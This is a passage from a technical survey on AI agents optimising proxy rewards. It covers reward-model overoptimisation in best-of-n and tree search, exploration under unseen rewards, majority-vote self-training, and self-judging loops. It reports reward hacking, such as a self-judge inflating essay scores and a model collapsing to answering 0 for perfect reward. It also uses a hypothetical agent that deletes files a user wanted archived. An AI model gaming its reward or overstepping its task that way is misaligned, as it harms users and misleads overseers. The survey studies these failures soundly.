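In every task, the environment supplies the reward. In Blocksworld, the agent receives 1 point for reaching the specified arrangement. In the cooking tasks, it receives 0.2 for chopping a correct ingredient and 1 for delivering the correct dish, and it loses 0.1 for a wrong dish. Deng and colleagues write that PlanU "effectively handles task uncertainty" in a simulated home, but the uncertainty there comes from actions that can fail, such as opening a microwave. The goal of watching television with chips and milk is fixed, and so is the test for reaching it.

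### Why more search does not correct the reward

A plan's estimated value can differ from what the plan is worth to the user for two reasons:

$$\hat{Q} = V_{\text{intended}} + \big(V_{\text{proxy}} - V_{\text{intended}}\big) + \text{sampling error}$$

More simulated runs shrink the sampling error, but the term in brackets is the same in every run. The estimates therefore converge on each plan's value under the proxy reward, and the search settles on the plan with the highest such value. A planner that handles random failures as well as PlanU does will find that plan sooner.

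Considering more plans brings a further problem, which appears even if the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler named it the optimiser's curse in 2006, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) recounts. If V̂ᵢ is an unbiased estimate of the true value Vᵢ of plan i, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat{V}_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{V}_i\big] \;=\; \max_i V_i$$

The left side is the average score of the plan the agent picks. The right side is the true value of the best plan available, which the chosen plan cannot exceed. The agent should therefore expect its chosen plan to be worth less than its score. The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses to derive the same bias for decisions based on data. The bias grows with the number of plans. If all plans are truly worth 0 and the errors in their scores follow a standard normal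 distribution, the highest score averages 0.56 with two plans, 1.54 with ten and 3.24 with a thousand.

Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites figures from a review. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

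Search can still help when the chosen plan turns out worse than the agent expected. If every plan's error has the same spread, the plan with the highest score also has the highest expected value, though the agent overestimates it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this for a proxy that equals the intended reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. The expected intended reward rises by the fraction Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) of any rise in the proxy, where X is the intended reward and Z the noise. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. In this model, more optimisation always helps a little. Search does harm only if the errors favour bad plans in some way.

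### Best-of-n and tree search against imperfect scores

Researchers have mostly measured such damage in best-of-n, the simplest kind of search. A language model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the agent returns the highest-scoring one. A reward model is usually a language model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller proxies on its preferences, using models from the GPT-3 series. As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. The curve fitted

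$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where d measures how far the selected answers depart from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and has vanished by d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted those up to n = 60,000. That is less of an extrapolation than it seems, since d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2.

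A rise and fall of this kind contradicts the simple noise model. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an explanation for questions with checkable answers. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the average scores of the two groups matter most. With many samples, the extremes decide, and the group with the wider spread wins. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

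$$n^\star = e^{z^2/2}, \qquad z = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

provided that μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c. Suppose right answers average 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The turning point is then about 7 samples. If the standard deviation of the wrong answers is 1.25 instead, it is about 3,000. A developer who sees accuracy still rising at n = 100 cannot assume that it will go on rising.

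Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a problem, mostly in mathematics and programming. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the reward models chose from more answers, accuracy rose slowly, levelled off or fell, depending on the reward model and problem set. The answers came from fairly old language models, so the results are better evidence about current reward models than about the best current agents.

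Tree search can show a similar weakness. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), search guided by a learned scoring model beat simple repeated sampling at first but fell behind it as the number of samples grew. Inaccurate scores cause this, since search does better with accurate ones. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) reports that search is more efficient with a perfect verifier than with a learned reward model. In *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), where a verifier supplied the reward, search stayed ahead of independent sampling. With 8 attempts, search found a correct answer 75.6% of the time and sampling 73.0%. With 128 attempts, the rates were 82.6% and 80.8%.

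All these proxies at least approximate the right goal. A misread task can be worse, because the proxy may score wrong plans higher from the start. Suppose the user wants the reports archived, but the reports agent always picks the sampled plan that frees the most disk space. If 40% of plans archive the reports and the rest free more space, an agent that samples one plan is right 40% of the time. With two samples, it archives only if both plans do, which happens 16% of the time, and with ten samples the chance is about 0.01%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern "immediate decline" and lists it alongside steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

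Existing remedies mostly assume the proxy is right on average. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores, assume the higher-scoring curve represents the right answers, and stop sampling near the estimated n*. This improved accuracy on the problem sets where best-of-n declined, and it saved computation. For the reports agent, though, the method would treat the deletions as the right answers, because they would form the higher-scoring curve. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes the selection more pessimistic without retraining the reward model.

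More training data for the proxy also has limits. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted departure from the original model. Optimising beyond K ≈ log M brings no further gain and risks a loss. If the formula holds exactly, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter. The theory allows for random mistakes in the comparisons, but it assumes that the underlying preferences are the intended ones. If the comparisons came from people who value free disk space, collecting a hundred times as many would make the reports agent more likely to delete.

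### Planning for the average reward

A planner can hold a belief over goals, b(g), and maximise the expected reward under that belief rather than rely on one reward function. Inverse reward design can produce this belief by treating a designer's stated reward as evidence about the intended one.

What the belief changes depends on whether the agent will observe anything that bears on the goal. Suppose first that it won't. The environment responds to its actions in the same way whatever the user wants, and the user stays silent. A policy π then produces the same distribution of runs for every g, so the order of averaging does not matter:

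$$\sum_g b(g)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,g)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \bar r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad \bar r(s,a)=\sum_g b(g)\,r(s,a,g)$$

The right side is an ordinary planning problem with a single reward function, r̄, the average of the candidates. The agent can compute r̄ once, discard the belief and run any standard planner.

In the reports example, r̄ is −14 for deleting and 6.4 for archiving, as before, so the agent archives. Using its whole belief leads the agent to a better choice than following only the likelier reading. But the agent still has no reason to seek more information about the task, because under these assumptions none is available.

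The average also depends on how large the scores for one reading are relative to those for another. If the scores in the deletion column are multiplied by ten, deleting is worth 100 to a user who wants deletion and archiving is worth 40. Deleting is still the best action for that user, but the averages become 40 for deleting and 28 for archiving, so the agent now deletes. A reward function that ranks actions correctly for each reading is therefore not enough. Someone also has to judge how much a success under one reading matters relative to a failure under another.

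If a developer averages the reward in advance, the agent never asks the user a question, even when the user could reply. This is because the planner values asking and then archiving at 6.4 minus the penalty for asking. If the planner instead updates the belief after the reply, its later actions can depend on what the user says. It can then delete for one user and archive for the other, scoring 10 either way before the penalty for asking.

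### Questions as part of the plan

In *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) built CUP, a planner that does this for shopping and film recommendations. It tries to identify the one item a user has in mind among 300 candidates. It starts by estimating how likely each candidate is, based on how closely it matches the conversation so far. At each of at most five turns, it either asks about an attribute, such as colour or genre, with two to four possible answers, or commits to an item. If all 300 items were equally likely, four questions would be just about enough to find the right one even if each question split the remaining items into four equal groups, so the system has little room for wasted questions.

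CUP uses Monte Carlo tree search, but the nodes of its tree are beliefs about what the user wants. A simulated reply leads to a new node with a different belief. For each action a, the system computes the expected information gain, which is the average drop in the entropy H of the belief b over the possible replies o:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a,b) = H(b) - \sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\,H(b \mid o)$$

The search explores actions with a higher information gain more. The reward for a simulated conversation is 1 for committing to the right item or -0.5 for committing to a wrong one, minus 0.1 for every turn, plus 0.2 times the information gain. When a real user replies, the system removes candidates that contradict the reply and reweights the rest. It usually commits once the belief is concentrated enough and one item has a probability of at least 0.8.

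With the small model Qwen3-4B, CUP found the right item in 82% to 90% of conversations, depending on the dataset. The best earlier method managed 56% to 70% and took slightly more turns. Ling and colleagues also removed parts of the planner, with these success rates in percent:

| Version | Beauty | Fashion | Home | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 53.4 | 50.6 | 57.3 | 52.0 |
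| Information gain, one step ahead | 65.2 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| Tree search without information gain | 72.7 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 81.6 |
| Full planner | 82.1 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 89.8 |

The version in the third row is the most relevant to the theory. It receives no reward for information itself, yet it scores about 18 to 30 points higher than random choice. Looking several turns ahead is enough to make good questions worthwhile, because they lead to better commitments later. The explicit bonus for information adds another 8 to 10 points, probably because 50 simulations per turn are too few to reveal the value of every question.

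More search also helped in this setting, raising the success rate on the beauty products from 72.9% with 10 simulations per turn to 84.3% with 100. The planner was rewarded for finding the item the user wanted, and it could infer from the replies which item that was likely to be. AssistanceZero also combines tree search with uncertainty about the goal. It plays an assistance game, a model in which a human and an agent share one reward function that only the human knows at the start.

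The experiment simplified the user's role. A language model played the user and answered questions based on the target item's attributes, which were in its prompt. The target was always among the 300 candidates. Real shoppers change their minds and misunderstand questions, which could eliminate the item they want, because CUP permanently removes an item after one contradictory answer. CUP sometimes failed even with good answers. In one failed conversation, the target rose from 73rd of 300 candidates to 11th of 53, then 6th of 11 and finally 3rd of 6, before CUP committed to a different item.

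## Exploration: what trying things out can and cannot reveal

CUP could find the right item because users' replies depended on what they wanted. Many agents get no replies and instead act, receive a score and adjust. To do this well, they must sometimes explore, which means choosing an action for what they may learn from it rather than for its likely score. Exploring is necessary because an option that scored badly on its first few trials may have done so by chance.

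### Optimism, Thompson sampling and novelty bonuses

An optimistic agent adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's average score and picks the option with the highest total, as the upper-confidence formula does in tree search. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) explains that the reward that follows either confirms the high estimate or lowers it, and a lower estimate leads the agent to try other options.

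In Thompson sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work, draws one of them at random and acts as if it were true. An option with a 10% chance of being the best therefore gets about 10% of the trials. In large environments, where such distributions are hard to compute, developers often use novelty bonuses, which are extra rewards for observations that are rare or hard to predict.

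Theorists judge exploration by regret, the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best option every time:

$$\text{Regret}_n = n\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\Big]$$

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option and r_t is the reward in trial t. For a repeated choice among a few options, good methods keep the worst-case regret after n trials to roughly √n. Ignoring constants, that is 100 after 10,000 trials, or 0.01 per trial, and the regret per trial keeps falling as n grows. But both μ* and r_t refer to the reward the agent receives, which may be a proxy for the intended goal.

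| Option | Average proxy reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose an optimistic agent chooses between these options with a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t counts all trials and n counts trials of that option. After about 1,000 trials of A, the bonus for A is 0.12, so the agent's confidence interval is roughly 0.9 ± 0.12. By then it has tried B only about 80 times, so its proxy regret is 80 × 0.3 = 24, which is excellent. But it has lost 0.4 of intended reward on each trial of A, or 400 in total. An agent that chose by coin toss would have lost only about 216 over the same number of trials.

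More trials would narrow the interval around 0.9 without bringing it any closer to 0.2. The reason is clearest from the rule for updating a belief over goals. After a history of actions a_t and observations o_t, the odds between two goals are

$$\frac{b(g_1 \mid h)}{b(g_2 \mid h)} = \frac{b(g_1)}{b(g_2)} \prod_t \frac{P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t, g_1)}{P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t, g_2)}$$

where h_t is the history before step t. If the feedback is equally likely under both goals, every factor in the product is 1 and the odds stay where they started. In the reports example, they are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in favour of deletion, and they would still be 1.5 after a thousand successful deletions. Exploration resolves only what the feedback depends on.

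An agent rewarded for novelty can fail to learn even what the environment would reveal. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent must pick a mode at the start and cannot change it later. In inspection mode, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays dark. In play mode, the display responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours that reveal nothing about the alarm. Over a long enough run, play mode earns more reward, whether the agent is rewarded for rare observations, for surprise or for influence over future observations. Yet an agent in inspection mode could simulate everything the display would have shown.

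Some other objectives avoid this problem. One is the total information an agent gains about which world it is in, which always rises when exploration improves if the set of possible worlds is finite. But Viteri and colleagues define a world by how it responds to actions. If every file and command behaves identically for two users with different wishes, the two cases count as the same world, so even perfect exploration in this sense would not tell the users apart.

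### Rewards that are hidden or costly to see

Partial monitoring is a general model of learning in which the learner chooses an action each round and sees a signal, but not necessarily the reward. The learner knows how signals and rewards relate to the hidden facts. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) gives the example of apple tasting. Tasting an apple shows whether it is rotten but makes it unsaleable, while selling a rotten one has a cost that the seller never observes.

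*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the proof that every finite game of this kind belongs to one of four classes. The descriptions below follow *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023).

| Class | Condition | Worst-case regret over n rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | The learner has nothing to learn | 0 |
| Easy | Informative actions cost little | about √n |
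| Hard | Informative actions cost a lot | about n^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | No information can identify the best action | proportional to n |

An agent that sees only the proxy reward cannot learn whether A or B is better. Suppose B is worth 0.6, and A is worth 0.9 if the proxy is accurate but only 0.2 if it is not. The agent sees the same signals in both cases, so any given strategy chooses A in the same expected fraction p of rounds in each. Its average loss per round is 0.3(1 − p) if the proxy is accurate and 0.4p if it is not. The larger of these losses is smallest at p = 3/7, where both equal about 0.17, so every strategy loses at least that much per round in one of the two cases.

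Kirschner and colleagues note that optimism and Thompson sampling fail in some games where learning is possible. They recommend information-directed sampling, which picks the mix of actions with the lowest ratio of squared expected loss to information gained. In every class of game, its worst-case loss grows at close to the best possible rate, though in hopeless games that rate is still a constant loss per round.

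Active reinforcement learning covers cases where the agent can choose to observe a reward but incurs a penalty for doing so, for instance because a person has to evaluate the result. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) deduct a fixed amount for every reward the agent observes. This moves a simple repeated choice from the easy class of problems to the hard one. Ignoring constants, regret after 10,000 rounds is about 464 instead of 100. Without the penalty, comparing two nearly equal options loses little reward because either choice is nearly the best, but with it, the agent loses the full amount for each observation however close the options are.

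An agent can't use optimism or Thompson sampling to decide when to pay to see a reward, because paying never increases the reward of the current action. An agent that values one observation at a time would stop paying too soon, because a single observation rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues argue that the best plan is to pay for a number of rounds at the start and then stop for good, because information is worth less when fewer rounds remain. The agent also doesn't need to see every reward. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position would not change any decision.

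In a monitored Markov decision process, a separate process called the monitor determines which rewards the agent can see. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large coin further away. The agent sees a coin's value only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one. Because it sees no reward, it keeps its high estimate and goes on collecting the small coin forever. Parisi and colleagues propose an algorithm that regularly sends the agent to the combination of situation and action it has tried least, even if the action looks bad, so the agent does press the button.

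Convergence results for monitored Markov decision processes, where an agent can't always see its reward, assume that the agent can always get from any situation to any other. This assumption fails if the agent can permanently delete a file. The results also assume that every reward is visible under some circumstances. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) drops the second assumption. In its example, one path leads to gold and another leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts, the paper's algorithm assumes the second path leads to the snake and takes the gold. The paper also proves the first bound on how much experience an agent needs to behave almost optimally under this kind of worst-case assumption.

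Both papers still assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the correct reward or nothing, so the observed reward they call a "proxy reward" is never wrong. The theory therefore doesn't cover option A, where the observed reward is 0.9 but the intended reward is 0.2. Treating the intended reward as permanently invisible would not help, because the algorithm would then assume the worst about both A and B and have no reason to prefer either.

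### Unfamiliar payoffs

Some economists also model aversion to ambiguity as assuming the worst. They call uncertainty risk when the probabilities are known and ambiguity when they are not. An earlier DeepMind paper, *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022), used meta-learning to train agents to respond to both. In meta-learning, an agent learns how to approach a new task by training on many related ones.

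The agents chose between urns of coloured marbles. Twenty agents learned that green marbles were worth 1, red marbles −1 and white marbles 0. The researchers then trained a further policy that received only the twenty agents' estimates of each urn's value. This training included blue marbles, which the twenty agents had never seen and therefore disagreed about. The policy learned to avoid urns that caused disagreement if blue marbles had negative value, and to prefer them if blue marbles had positive value. It did the same with urns containing yellow marbles, which were new to every part of the system.

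The ambiguity here concerns unfamiliar objects with unknown payoffs or probabilities. Drawing a yellow marble and seeing its payoff, which is correct by definition, would remove the ambiguity. Grau-Moya and colleagues did not study doubt about what a designer wants. An agent that responds only to this kind of ambiguity might hesitate over a file type it had never seen, but it would have no reason to hesitate over familiar reports that it had deleted many times.

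### Preparing for a goal that arrives later

An agent can also explore before it has any goal. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), the agent first explores without seeing rewards. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must find a nearly optimal policy from its records alone. The method has four steps:

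1. For each state, the agent learns policies that reach it, using an artificial reward of 1 for getting there.
2. It runs these policies at random and records what happens.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities from the records.
4. When the real reward function arrives, it plans with those estimates.

An agent that explores before knowing its reward, and must be ready for any reward, needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and ε the permitted error. With a reward known in advance, the figure is SAH²/ε², so in an environment with 1,000 states, not knowing the goal multiplies the exploration needed by about 1,000. The agent needs the extra episodes because it must learn the probability of every possible next state, rather than only the average value of what follows each action.

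An agent needs less exploration when it has fewer possible goals to prepare for. Ridel and Cohen (2026) prove in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that the extra factor of S, the number of states, is unavoidable for arbitrary rewards when transition probabilities can change from step to step. If the reward comes from a fairly small class known beforehand, the factor disappears when the required accuracy is high. An agent that knows the user wants either deletion or archiving therefore has much less to prepare for.

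The theory applies to environments with a finite list of states, and somebody has to supply the reward function after the exploration. Jin and colleagues write that learning the reward is usually not what makes reinforcement learning resource-intensive, because an agent that explores well will encounter the rewards along the way. That is reasonable if the agent can observe rewards in the environment. The method also has to try every action many times in every state it can reasonably reach. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a user's computer it would include deleting the reports.

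### Games without a stated goal

Agents can discover a goal by trying actions, provided the environment signals success. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests this with visual puzzle games without instructions or a stated objective. The agent has to work out from the screen what its actions do and what counts as winning.

*OPINE-World* (2026) describes "goal-directed falsification", in which the agent guesses the winning condition, plans a route to it and acts. The agent completes the level if the guess is right; otherwise, the failure is evidence against the guess. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them against everything it has observed.

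Scores on these games compare how many actions the agent takes with how many people take when playing for the first time. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a special test set-up.

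Current models can therefore identify an unstated goal efficiently by experiment. This is possible because the games show whether the agent has succeeded or failed. The agent learns from the description reproduced in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) that it should reach a state called WIN and avoid one called GAME_OVER, and that it can restart a level after failing. An agent working on a folder of old reports gets no such signal and may be unable to undo a wrong guess.

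### Evidence of intent in files and records

A folder can still contain evidence of what the user wants, because it reflects their habits and plans. Suppose the reports agent finds that the user moved last year's reports to a folder called "Archive". If 80% of users who want archiving have such a folder, and 20% of those who want deletion do, the odds of deletion fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.27. Deleting is the better action only above a probability of 0.91. To change the agent's choice from the original odds of 1.5, evidence for deletion would have to be at least 6.7 times as common among users who want deletion as among those who want archiving. A written policy of destroying reports after a year might be strong enough.

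Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, built an agent that looks for such evidence. In one example, a user asks the agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other items. An agent that places the order at once buys those too. Before each action that changes data, ACCORD has a second agent check the proposed action against what the first agent has already seen and look up missing facts with read-only commands. The second agent then approves the action or returns the conflicting evidence to the first.

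The main tests used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across nine simulated everyday apps. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-5-mini.

| Version | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.7 | 42.0 |
| Prompt to survey the environment first | 61.9 | not reported |
| Prompt to inspect contents instead of guessing | 69.6 | 54.2 |
| Both prompts | 72.0 | 60.4 |
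| Both prompts and a check before each change | 78.0 | 62.6 |

A general survey on its own slightly reduced success. Jiang and colleagues suggest that facts gathered before the agent knows what it will do can be many steps back by the time it needs them. Having the agent criticise its own proposals without looking anything up also reduced success, to 60.1% and 40.1%. On the harder tasks, the two prompts alone produced most of the improvement. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also improved on those tasks, from 73.4% to 84.2%.

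These gains reflect both kinds of uncertainty. In 37% of 30 failed AppWorld runs, the agent never fetched the information it needed, and in 33% it overlooked information it already had. The missing information was sometimes technical, such as the name of a data field, and had nothing to do with what the user wanted. AppWorld's tasks also have checkable right answers, so the results do not show how often real files would settle what a real request means.

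Robots can look for evidence in a similar way. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) presents CLUE, in which a language model forms hypotheses about what an instruction refers to and tests them by moving around, inspecting things and handling objects.

An agent first has to notice that it lacks information about the task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through a run and let models either act or ask what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol took another action instead of asking in 81.3% of its responses in simulated homes, 36.7% in simulated science experiments and 94.6% in an online shop. Some of those actions may have been sensible, since the record of earlier steps contained clues about the task, and exploratory steps such as opening a cupboard to look inside were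 also counted as actions.

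## Self-improvement: how a misreading is reinforced

An agent that explores learns about its environment, and a self-improving agent also changes itself. It uses the results of past attempts at the task to revise its answer, its memory, its code or the model it runs on. If it has misread the task, these changes can make the same misreading more likely next time.

### The loop and the source of its feedback

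Self-improvement methods repeat four steps:

1. Attempt: the agent produces an answer or carries out a run.
2. Evaluation: a person, a program or a model scores the result.
3. Selection: a rule decides which attempts or changes to keep.
4. Revision: the system rewrites the answer, adds to the memory, retrains the model or edits the code.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write one round of the loop as

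$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

where θ stands for the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, τ is the record of its run on task i, and r is the feedback. Apart from the wording of the task, which the agent may have misread, the user's wishes can influence the update only through r. The main methods differ in where r comes from.

In Self-Refine, a model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, so the feedback comes from the model itself. In Reflexion, an agent that has failed writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. A failed test may show that the attempt failed, but the model itself judges why. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) classes Reflexion as a "curated-memory agent" because the notes change while the model stays the same.

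STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, has a model write out its reasoning on problems with an answer key, then trains it on the reasoning that reaches the right answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model can also receive the answer to a problem it cannot solve and write plausible reasoning that leads to it. Because the feedback comes from the key, the model would learn to argue convincingly for deletion if the key for "clean up the old reports" were "delete".

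Self-rewarding models score their own answers without an answer key. Majority-vote methods reward whichever answer the model gives most often. Agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code and use a benchmark to decide which versions are better.

### Majority vote as a reward

*TTRL* (2025) introduced majority-vote rewards for training a model on the questions it has to answer when no correct answers are provided. The model answers each question many times. A program finds the most common answer and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

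If each of N samples is independently right with probability p, and N is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k>N/2} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

This probability approaches 1 as N grows if p is above 0.5, and 0 if p is below 0.5. Suppose the reports agent reads the request as "delete" with probability 0.6. The majority then favours deletion about 73% of the time with 9 samples and about 98% of the time with 101. If the user wanted the reports archived, the extra samples make a wrong label more likely.

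Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. Let V be the chance that the sampled majority differs from the answer the model favours overall. The label is wrong with probability V if the favourite is right, and with probability 1 − V if the favourite is wrong. With m samples, each right with probability ρ,

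$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

so V shrinks quickly as m grows, but extra samples cannot correct a wrong favourite. Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer generally can't detect a wrong favourite without outside supervision, because a decisive wrong majority looks just like a decisive right one.

Training on the labels then removes the doubt. Suppose the agent receives many such requests, takes 9 samples for each, trains until it chooses "delete" as often as "delete" appears in the labels, and then repeats the procedure.

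| Rounds of training | Probability of "delete" | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.001 |

No user has given any input during these three rounds. If 60% of users want deletion, the agent's original probabilities were correct, and training has made them inaccurate. Ten samples will also now almost always agree, so the agent can no longer use disagreement among them as a warning.

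Real training does not follow this simple rule, but *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward still makes the probability of the most likely answer converge to 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the vote discards any information in the minority answers. In the reports example, this includes the 40% of samples that chose archiving, which were the agent's best reason to ask the user.

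### Gains and losses on questions with known answers

Majority-vote training often works well in mathematics, where a model's most common answer is frequently right. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, tested seven models on five benchmarks and found that this training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that the method initially improved a model about as much as training on the true answers did, but that performance could collapse with longer training. The remedy was to stop training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when.

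*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes such a collapse. A small model trained on science questions learned to answer every question with 0. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it worked out the correct amount, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. It received a perfect reward because all its samples gave the same answer.

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at many individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems during training. Across three models, 44.5% of problems were solvable from the start and stayed so, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems that the models could solve at first. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse on 53.8% of the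 problems in one benchmark, while its overall score there rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Once a wrong answer had won the vote, the right one rarely recovered.

The paper calls the gains largely an illusion of learning. That seems too harsh for its strongest model, Qwen3-4B, whose average score rose from 19.3% to 57.6%. A model that reliably gives an answer it used to find only occasionally has become more useful, even if it has acquired no new ability.

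Lin, Kuai and colleagues also propose a safeguard that tracks how often the majority answer changes and weakens or skips training on problems where a wrong answer may be taking over. For Llama-3.2-3B, it reduced the share of damaged problems from 60.2% to 28.0%. It would do less for a misreading that the model favoured from the start, because the majority answer then never changes and the safeguard only slightly reduces the reward.

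### Models that judge their own work

The best-known early experiment on self-refinement, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. The same model acted as both author and judge of 23 college application essays. Over five rounds, the judge scored the essay and gave advice, and the author rewrote it. Three people scored each version using the judge's written criteria, and nobody saw two versions from the same series.

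With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. This is reward hacking without training, since the model's parameters never changed. A copy of the judge that received one essay at a time, without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when author and judge received different amounts of the history. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. The shared history evidently caused much of the gap, so withholding the earlier exchange from the judge may help.

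Training on self-judgements can widen the gap further. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on those judgements. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. Zhou had prevented the model from reasoning in writing to keep its accuracy low. When it could reason in writing, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 0.09. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even when all three had to agree.

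Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's helped far more, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself.

That limit is low for arithmetic but high for a shared misreading. If the reports agent's judge also chooses deletion with probability 0.6, it will approve a deletion 60% of the time when the user wanted archiving. After the three rounds of training in the table, it would approve almost all such deletions. If the judge commits to its own answer first, the agent's answer can't influence it, but both still interpret the request in the same way.

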